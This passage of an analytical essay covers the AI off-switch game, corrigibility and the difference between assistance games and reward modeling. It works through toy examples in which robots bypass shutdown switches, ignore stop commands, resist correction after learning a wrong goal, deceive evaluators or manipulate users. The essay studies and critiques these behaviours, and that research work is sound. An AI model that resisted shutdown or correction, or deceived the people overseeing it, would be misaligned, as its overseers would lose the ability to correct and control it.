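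P(action is bad and she stops it) × average harm > P(action is good and she stops it) × average benefit.

For the cook who errs 10% of the time, the left side is 0.4 × 0.9 × 8 = 2.88 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. The difference is the 2.28 in the table.

The inequality shows which mistakes give a robot a reason to bypass the switch. If a cook approves everything, the robot loses nothing by waiting, because it does what it would have done anyway. But if she stops more than about 53% of the good proposals, the robot does better by ignoring her, even if she also stops every bad one. This is awkward, because many people would want whoever guards an off switch to stop too many proposals rather than too few.

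Making a robot more uncertain about its goals can strengthen its incentive to accept being switched off, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

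A robot can also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, a person knows her operating system's version, and her assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

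Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. Its question then doesn't tell her which code it has. On version 1.0, she expects −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects 2, so she agrees. They earn 1 on average.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. They earn 1.75 on average, the most they can get without another way to communicate.

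Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. Another version of the game has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, and they earn 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and they earn about 1.33, compared with about 1.17 if the assistant always asked.

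If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. In the original file example, she would then run only compatible code and they would earn 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited ability to send messages can make an optimal assistant defer less.

These assistants avoid shutdown because doing so maximizes the person's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff function may leave out some of what she wants. If it does, an action that looks optimal in the game may be one she would have wanted to stop.

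### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The original robot makes one decision, so it loses no future opportunities by switching off. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave consider a 100-round game in which the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that she would rather have it off than have it take that action. But there are 99 rounds left and the other action might be good, so the robot ignores the command, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the other action.

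They fix this by adding a third response, "wait", which lets the human reject one proposal without telling the robot to shut down. If she still tells it to shut down, the robot can infer that none of its other actions is worth staying on for.

Repeated play also makes the human more likely to err, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. A robot that accounts for this has more reason to disregard her judgment. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she approve only plans that require the robot to ask her again before each small, simple step.

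A commenter on their post doubts that people can always judge small steps safely. A person could approve each bit that an AI system sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message would do.

Frequent questions also take up the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but almost useless. An optimal robot will therefore sometimes act without asking. In the chilli example, even a perfectly rational cook isn't worth asking if the question lowers the payoff by more than 3.2.

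Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in how the robots in their examples fail. The robot in the 100-round game disobeys the shutdown command, but it does not carry out the action that the human rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying which failures are still reasonably safe. Their examples don't establish how often failures would be this mild, particularly if the robot's model of the human is wrong.

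### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the kitchen could work out from the cook's old shopping lists whether she likes chilli, with a 1% chance of error. Disabling the switch and reading the lists is worth about 5.91, compared with 5.08 for deferring to a cook who errs 10% of the time.

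Fully updated deference is a general version of this problem. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain also has a reason to learn as much as it can. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing more from the human's decisions and has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, to Russell's research centre.

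A robot that is still very uncertain about its goals may resist shutdown if it expects to learn later what to do, because shutting down now would prevent it from using that knowledge.

It may not matter much if a robot stops deferring once it has an accurate view of what the human wants. The danger is that it stops after learning the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI system whose makers think they have programmed it to optimize their preferences. In fact, it plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure which colour that is, it has a reason to study people's tastes, but nothing it could learn about colours would make it give up on paperclips.

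Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist people who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about how to follow its instructions, but the mistake is in the instructions themselves.

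### Is the robot's model to blame?

In 2018, Ryan Carey applied this kind of criticism to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), showing that an error in the programmed reward function can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose the chilli robot's programmers never considered that chilli might make someone ill, so the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that chilli is worth +10 and 0.4 that it is worth +2. It expects 6.8 from acting and 6.12 from waiting for a cook who errs 10% of the time. The robot is uncertain about U, but it has ruled out that stopping is better, so it bypasses the switch. If the cook reaches for the switch because chilli makes her ill, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake.

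Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that the fault here lies in the robot's model. One commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argues that human irrationality is mostly not a problem if the robot knows exactly how people are irrational and its prior gives enough weight to their true values. On this view, fully updated deference causes trouble only when the prior or the model of human behaviour is wrong.

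Gleave largely agrees, and gives the example of a robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, the robot may decide she is biased against admitting her plain tastes. Gleave adds that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. The discussion also includes some remedies, such as having the robot consider many models of human behaviour instead of relying on one.

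The reply is right about what goes wrong, but it gives little reassurance about shutdown. People want an off switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake that nobody has noticed. A guarantee that holds only if the prior and the human model are right is weakest in that situation. Considering more models helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

According to the commenter, a CIRL robot lets people correct its beliefs about the goal, but not necessarily the rule it uses to infer the goal from their behaviour. If the cook says that the robot is misreading her, it interprets that statement with the same faulty rule. The commenter would like people to be able to correct the system at every level, including this rule, but knows of no good mathematical formulation of this.

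Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is achievable or desirable, and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Such an assistant would avoid the constant questions about mugs and plates, but calibration again depends on a good model.

### Learning the uncertainty from data

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study how the robot's uncertainty might arise in practice. In their game, the robot learns the human's tastes from her comparisons, for example between risottos made with different amounts of butter. It then chooses whether to make a new recipe at once, keep her current one or let her decide.

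"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot uncertain about a rational human's preferences always has reason to let her decide whether to switch it off. If her choices are noisy, the robot has reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her preferences and also expects her decision to be worth more than acting on its own best guess.

They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only a single best estimate of her tastes, the kind a standard reward model supplies, never deferred. Robots that represented uncertainty with any of three methods sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference.

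Benavoli and colleagues conclude that systems which ignore uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the experiment, in which the robot makes the risotto without asking, because a robot that doesn't ask first may still stop when someone tells it to.

A robot is less likely to defer to the human if communicating with her reduces utility. If letting her decide causes any such loss, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. Without the loss, it would be indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself.

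Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two AI agents, each of which can act alone or ask for human supervision. They call the game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. In some games, an agent becomes more likely to ask as the human becomes less rational, the opposite of what one would expect from the single-robot game. This happens when the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, so each has to consider how the other will respond. So even if each agent would defer to a human when it is the only agent, a designer can't assume that both will defer when they interact.

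### Steering a robot that has no off switch

Lazarski and Fisac show how a person might correct a robot's belief about her goal with a single action. In their block-building game, two blocks are already in place, and the human and the robot each add one more. Suppose she wants both new blocks at the side, while the only other possible design has one at the side and one on top. If she places a block at the side, this is the only sensible move for her design, but it is one of two equally good moves for the other. A robot that treats her as working alone therefore raises its probability for her design from b to at most

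b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still thinks she probably wants the other design and puts its block on top. If b starts below one third, she has no move that gets the robot to build what she wants.

Now suppose the robot expects her to consider how it will interpret her move. If she wanted the other design, she could have placed her block on top, which would have been just as good for building it and avoided confusion. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants both blocks there. If she is perfectly rational, it becomes certain of her design after this one move, whatever it believed at the start.

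Lazarski and Fisac prove that this way of reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and sending that signal carries no penalty. Their robot is easier to steer because it learns the person's goal faster, whereas the off-switch robot accepts correction because it is still uncertain about the goal. A careless move by the person could mislead their robot, as it could any robot that expects to be taught.

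### Rewarding deference directly

Instead of relying on the robot's uncertainty, designers could reward it for deferring. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate scores, which Nayebi calls utility heads. In order of priority, they reward the system for:

1. Waiting for human approval
2. Keeping the off switch available
3. Telling the truth
4. Avoiding actions that would close off future options
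5. Doing its task well

The system maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that stop task performance from outweighing the safety scores. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and no task outcome is worth more than B in either direction, one of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

For example, let B be 10 and the weights be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The system scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting has a weighted advantage of 2 × 43 = 86, far more than the 0.28 that the overconfident chilli robot loses by deferring to a fallible cook.

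The advantage is the same whatever the system believes about U, so the system doesn't stop deferring just because it has learned more. This addresses the central weakness of relying on uncertainty. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an optimal system waits for approval even if the human makes mistakes or it and the human have different private information.

A system that always waits can still do harm, because the human may approve a bad action. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human guarantees the other. To show that the single-round system is not harmful on average, Nayebi has to assume that switching it off is safe and that the human always switches it off when she expects stopping to be better.

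Nayebi's results for longer tasks are less reassuring. They put an upper bound on the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, provided that errors in its learned scores and its planning are small enough. But they guarantee that people benefit overall only if the worst expected task result in any round is at least B, the best result possible in a single round, and hardly any real task would meet that condition.

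Under the proposal, any action without approval also counts as a failure, so the system would have to ask before each step, however trivial, like the robot that asks about every mug. A designer could let the system take some steps without asking, but would then need a reliable rule for which ones.

Developers would also have to train the system to recognize deference, truthfulness and irreversible actions. Nayebi describes this as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting the right data and evaluating the results well. It is probably easier than learning everything a person wants, but a mistake in the deference score could leave the system confident that it was deferring when it was not.

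## Does treating reward modeling as an assistance game distort the debate about corrigibility?

Treating reward modeling as an assistance game distorts arguments about why a system would let people correct it. The assistance-game argument for deference depends on what the acting system believes about its goal, and a system trained with a reward model need not have such beliefs. Other arguments, such as the warning that a wrong model of human behaviour produces wrong rewards, apply to both approaches. Clear cases of experts being misled by this mix-up are rare, and some well-known disputes are about the meaning of "corrigibility" instead.

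### A substitution test

Confusing assistance games with reward modeling matters when a claim that is true of one is false of the other. "Assistance games need a model of how people behave" stays true if "reward modeling" replaces "assistance games", so confusing the two does no harm there. But "a robot in an assistance game keeps learning what a person wants while it works" becomes false, in the standard case, for a robot trained with a reward model, and any conclusion that relies on it then fails too.

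The test shows where an argument could go wrong, but not whether anyone was misled. It also has to allow for words that change meaning during the swap. In this debate, "uncertainty" and "game" cause the most trouble.

### Three things called uncertainty

Suppose a company is building a kitchen robot and doesn't know how people feel about chilli, so the designers are uncertain about the right reward. Their uncertainty is a good reason to learn the reward from people and to fit an off switch, but the robot doesn't share it. The robot can be certain of the wrong reward even while its designers have doubts.

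The company then trains five reward models, called an ensemble, on different samples of people's comparisons. Three of the models score adding chilli at +10 and two score it at −8, while leaving it out scores 0. Their disagreement is a measure of statistical error. The average score is 2.8, so a robot trained on the average adds chilli. The standard deviation of the scores is about 8.8, and more careful developers might subtract half of it from the average. Chilli then scores 2.8 − 4.4 = −1.6, so the trained robot leaves it out for everybody, including people who love chilli, and has no reason to ask any of them. The ensemble has made the robot more cautious, which may well be an improvement, but it hasn't made the robot defer to anyone.

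With run-time goal uncertainty, the robot itself is unsure what the cook in front of it wants, as the chilli robot is in the off-switch game. Adding chilli is again worth 2.8 on average, but this robot can let the cook decide, which is worth 6 if she is rational.

Collecting more data can remove statistical error without reducing run-time uncertainty. Suppose 60% of cooks prefer soup with chilli, and the company gathers millions of comparisons from all of them without recording who made which. Every reward model will converge to the same score difference in favour of chilli, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With the statistical error gone, a robot that maximizes the score adds chilli every time. Yet the next cook still has a 40% chance of preferring soup without it, so a robot that tracked her tastes would have as much reason to ask her as before.

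| Kind of uncertainty | Where it is | What reduces it | Does the off-switch argument use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' ignorance of the right reward | In the people who build the system | Research into what people want | No, although it is a reason to want an off switch |
| Statistical error in a reward model | In the estimate that developers use for training | More or better comparisons | Not by itself |
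| Run-time goal uncertainty | In the acting system | Evidence that arrives while the system works | Yes, if the system also learns from the human's decision |

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot will want to preserve its off switch only if it is uncertain about how good the outcome would be and treats the human's actions as important observations about that. The designers' ignorance meets neither requirement, because both apply to the robot.

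Developers could turn the ensemble into the right kind of uncertainty, but only by changing the training. For each practice session, they could pick one of the five reward models at random and use it both to decide whether a simulated cook accepts the chilli and to score the robot. Asking would then earn 6 on average, compared with 2.8 for adding chilli without asking, so training would favour asking. But this setup is an assistance game, with the five reward models as its possible goals.

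### The training process and the system it produces

An assistance game can describe how developers train a system or how the trained system makes decisions. For example, you can describe a chatbot company and its users as the two players. The company doesn't know exactly what users want, so it watches how they react and adjusts the next version.

Hadfield-Menell's comments in the interview with Filan support this description. He says it is only in academic settings that people collect their training data, stop, and then run the system on a test set. In practice, developers keep adjusting a model as their goals and the world change. If the whole process is the game, reward modeling is a part of it, and the learning continues after release.

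Treating reward modeling as an assistance game is a reasonable way to study it. Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, useful for working out how people can express goals to machines and where this fails. Hadfield-Menell thinks that building a present-day system as the solution to such a game would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods can't track uncertainty about objectives well enough for a system powerful enough to be a threat. Hadfield-Menell does expect it to help with nearer-term problems, such as recommender systems that optimize whatever is easy to measure.

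But we can't predict how the robot in the kitchen will behave from a game between a company and its customers. Suppose the March version puts chilli in everything, customers complain, and the April version leaves it out. The company has learned from the complaints, but the March robot hasn't. If a customer had reached for its off switch in March, the company's readiness to learn would have given the robot no reason to let her press it.

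A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* divides the task of achieving corrigibility into two steps, finding a formalism that gives corrigibility and building an AI system that uses it while running. The commenter considers both hard, and attributes to Rohin Shah the point that deep learning makes the second especially hard.

Shah reasons that training searches for a program that scores well, and that the intelligence lies in the program it finds rather than in the search. To be safe in the way an assistance game is meant to be, the program itself would have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by observing them. Developers can't write that in, because they can only constrain what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs behave the same way on those inputs.

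Two kitchen robots might both ask about chilli throughout training, one because it has calculated that the answer is worth having and the other out of habit. Tests that used only chilli would not reveal the difference. In a kitchen with peanuts, which neither has met before, the first robot would ask whether anyone has an allergy, while the second would add the peanuts without asking.

Training on an assistance game or with a reward model therefore doesn't determine whether the resulting system reasons as a player in such a game. Even the AssistanceZero assistant in Minecraft worked just as well when it no longer used its explicit predictions of the plan. People can't tell from the name of the training method whether a system is uncertain about its goal, so they have to study the system.

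### "It is uncertain what we want, so it will defer"

Russell has made the best-known version of this claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls uncertainty about objectives central to keeping control of increasingly capable machines. In *AI* (Russell, 2024), a talk to other safety researchers, he said that machines that solve assistance games will defer to humans, change only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed, and in the extreme case be "happy to be switched off".

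In an assistance game, the robot has reason to let a human stop it if it thinks that stopping could be better and trusts the human to judge this. The argument loses its main premise when applied to a system trained with a reward model. The developers may be unsure about the reward, and the reward model may have large errors, but the trained system may still have no belief about the reward that the human's decision could change.

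Looser wording makes the swap easier to miss. The abstract of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) begins with the claim that a "value learning system" has incentives to follow shutdown instructions if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. The title names the CIRL framework, but "value learning" can also cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a reader could take the sentence as reassurance about chatbots.

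A chatbot with no goal uncertainty won't necessarily resist shutdown. To predict that it would, we'd need to know that it pursues some goal over time, that staying on helps it achieve that goal, and that it can interfere with the switch. A system might also stop on command because developers trained it to. So a reward-modeling system's acceptance of shutdown doesn't confirm the off-switch argument, nor does its resistance refute it.

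Confusing reward modeling with assistance games distorts the claim about corrigibility more than any other claim examined here. It removes the reason to expect deference, but the claim still sounds plausible.

### "Rewards cannot be recovered from behaviour"

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2017 that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, because any behaviour is consistent with any reward if the person plans badly in a particular way. Their claim was about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but it also applies to reward models and assistance games, since both need a theory of how people's choices reflect their wishes.

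The harm caused by the remaining ambiguity does change. Suppose the robot that learned a reward of 1.8 for slicing bread, then moved to a kitchen with a blunt knife where it could collect that reward forever, assigns equal probability to the reward function it learned and a second one under which slicing earns nothing by itself. Endless slicing is worth 18 under the first and 0 under the second, for an average of 9. Soup is worth only 3.6 under both, so if the robot has stopped learning, it will slice forever.

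A robot that can still learn would do better to ask. It could then choose soup in one case and slicing in the other, for an average reward of (3.6 + 18)/2 = 10.8. Even if asking delays everything by one step, with later rewards discounted by 10%, it is worth about 9.7. Both robots face the same ambiguity, but only this one can resolve it by asking. The mix-up therefore doesn't change the impossibility result. It distorts only the conclusions people draw from it, for example that an ambiguous reward must lead to bad behaviour.

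### "A wrong model of the human is a severe problem"

In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), one of the post's authors writes that misspecifying the human model is a severe problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) "as well as for other reward modeling approaches". The word "other" implies that CIRL is a kind of reward modeling, so here an expert is merging the two terms.

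Treating reward modeling as an assistance game does no harm there, because the claim is true of both. The comment's proposed remedies could also apply to both. The author would rather design systems that tolerate inaccurate models of people than try to perfect the models, since eliminating the errors seems impossible without fully simulating human minds.

Carey's more specific result is that errors in the programmed reward function can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. This transfers less easily to a system trained with a reward model, because that system may never have had the incentive. The same kind of error can still make it pursue the wrong thing.

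### "The method rewards deceiving evaluators"

Laidlaw and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling the people who judge it, and that assistance games remove this incentive because the reward depends on the user's true goal. If RLHF counts as an assistance game, both claims apply to the same system and contradict each other.

Suppose an assistant writes a program that looks good but fails, which is worth −1 to the user. The judge doesn't notice the fault, so the reward model learns to score such programs at +2. In a game whose payoff is what the user wants, the assistant has done badly, but training still gives it a reward of 2. The game's true payoff defines what the assistant ought to do, but the assistant's incentive comes from the score used in training.

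Swapping the terms therefore changes whether this claim is true. The change is dangerous because relabelling RLHF as an assistance game would seem to remove a fault while leaving the training the same. The contrast is weaker for a working assistance game in which a language model judges success, because the assistant can gain by fooling that judge. A fair comparison would be between the formal game and an ideal version of RLHF with a perfect evaluator, or between working versions of both.

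### Does shutdown separate the two approaches at all?

One of Shah's reasons for thinking that the mix-up does little harm concerns shutdown. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Adam Gleave remarks that *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* doesn't address corrigibility directly. The person replying says this was deliberate, because shutdown corrigibility didn't seem to be a difference between assistance games and reward learning, and "optimal policies for both would tend to avoid shutdown". That person is almost certainly Shah, the paper's first author, since the reply gives the reason for a choice made in the paper.

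The point is sound, but easy to miss when the off-switch game is the only example. Suppose the kitchen robot could cook ten more dinners, each worth 2 to the cook if made without chilli. It proposes chilli, and she presses the off switch. An assistance-game robot concludes that she dislikes chilli but stays on, as in the 100-round game, because ten dinners without chilli are worth 20 and shutting down is worth 0. A robot with a fixed reward that favours chilli also stays on, because staying on lets it collect more reward.

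Both robots fail if corrigibility means shutting down when told to. If it means accepting correction, the assistance-game robot passes because it leaves out the chilli, but the other robot fails because it adds the chilli anyway.

The post adds a "wait" response to its game, which would make the robots differ on shutdown too. If the cook could say "wait" but presses the off switch anyway, an assistance-game robot that trusts her judgment shuts down, while the fixed-reward robot infers nothing from either signal. Shah's claim therefore holds as a tendency, especially for capable systems that expect to be useful for a long time, but it doesn't make the two approaches equivalent.

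### Russell's contrast with existing systems

Russell gives the strongest reasons for keeping reward modeling and assistance games apart, though his description of current systems has changed. In a May 2023 interview with CNN, he described RLHF as a technical term for telling a model "Good dog!" or "Bad dog!". He then said that all the technology built so far involves putting in a fixed objective, and that a system that starts out not knowing what people want would need a different foundation. He said this would mean redeveloping the theory and the algorithms, and that perhaps fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it.

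If reward modeling is already a kind of assistance game, this contrast disappears, and Russell seems to be asking for something that every chatbot company already has. The fixed-objective description fits the usual form of RLHF, in which the reward model stays the same while the language model trains against it. It fits a company's overall training process less well, because developers collect new judgments and train again.

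In the 2024 talk, Russell said that large language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective". Russell argued that because they learn to imitate people, they are likely to acquire human goals and pursue them on their own behalf. Russell's example was AI systems that try to persuade humans to marry them, a goal that is normal for a person but deviant for a machine.

The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is read as describing what engineers optimize during training and the later one as describing what the trained model ends up pursuing. The 2024 account covers how a model might pick up human goals from text, but not how RLHF, which trains it further on people's judgments, affects those goals. Neither statement establishes whether a chatbot is uncertain about what its user wants.

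Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time", Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want. Russell considers that unattainable, and also rejects the idea of alignment as a one-time process after which people can leave the system to work on its own.

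This criticism applies to a model that learns a reward and then acts on it, but not to an assistance game in which the machine keeps learning. Someone who treats the two as the same would find it hard to see what Russell is objecting to.

Calling RLHF an assistance game would also wrongly turn the scrapped model into evidence against Russell. It would imply that developers have tried his proposal at enormous scale and produced deceptive systems, when standard RLHF lacks the feature he recommends. But RLHF's failure isn't evidence that Russell's approach would have worked, and nothing in these accounts traces the deception to the reward model. The same caution applies to successes. Shah has described chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "very assistance-flavored" and counts this as a successful prediction for assistance games, but he doubts that research on CIRL did much to bring it about.

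The table collects the results of the substitution test.

| Claim | Who made it | What happens after the swap | Does the mix-up distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that is uncertain what we want will defer | Russell, 2024 | True of assistance games under conditions; unsupported for reward modeling | Yes, badly |
| Behaviour alone can't reveal the reward | Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017 | True of both, but only a system that keeps learning can reduce the harm | Only the conclusions people draw |
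| A wrong human model is a severe problem | An author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, 2022 | True of both | No |
| The method rewards deceiving evaluators | Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025 | True of RLHF, false of the formal game, possible in a game with a fallible judge | Yes |
| Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown | Apparently Shah, on a 2022 post | True of both as a tendency | Not for shutdown, but it hides a difference in accepting correction |
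| Existing technology puts in a fixed objective | Russell, 2023 | True of typical reward modeling, false of assistance games | Yes |

### Who has been talking past whom?

Gleave complains of "an awful lot of talking past each other" in debates about CIRL and corrigibility. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of critics who treat Carey's result as a refutation, although, as far as Gleave knows, Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors never believed that CIRL solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This is a misunderstanding about how widely Carey's result applies, and neither side confuses CIRL with reward modeling.

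Other disputes are about the word "corrigibility". In one online exchange, a critic argued that a CIRL system accepts corrections only while it has less common sense than people do. The defender replied that this depends instead on whether people have information the system lacks. Parents are far more capable than small children, but when a child cries in pain, they stop doing whatever was hurting it.

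The critic answered that such a parent has learned a new fact without changing their goals, and that parents often overrule children for the children's own good. The critic thought corrigibility was supposed to help when the system's goals have gone wrong. The defender hadn't claimed that CIRL provides this, only that behaviour resembling corrigibility can follow from ordinary goal-seeking when people know something the machine doesn't. Both could be right, and clarifying the names of the training methods wouldn't have helped them.

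In at least one discussion of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, someone mistakenly summarized its main argument as a case for reward modeling, then objected that systems built this way would still try to preserve themselves, even with well-specified goals. A commenter replied that Russell talks more about IRL and CIRL. The objection may be correct, but Russell's uncertainty argument is an attempt to answer it, and the summary replaced that argument with reward modeling, which doesn't include it.

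In another discussion, a self-described non-expert recommended IRL as Russell's solution. The commenter expected an "IRL-based AI" to ask permission and obey almost any request early on, because designers would build in uncertainty about what people want. Once it learned that people value their health, it might propose throwing away a smoker's cigarettes and, if she objected, manipulate or deceive her into doing it herself, for example with an impassioned speech. This is a fair description of an assistance game, including how its deference can decline as it learns. But standard IRL only produces a reward function, so a system built with it could manipulate the smoker from the start.
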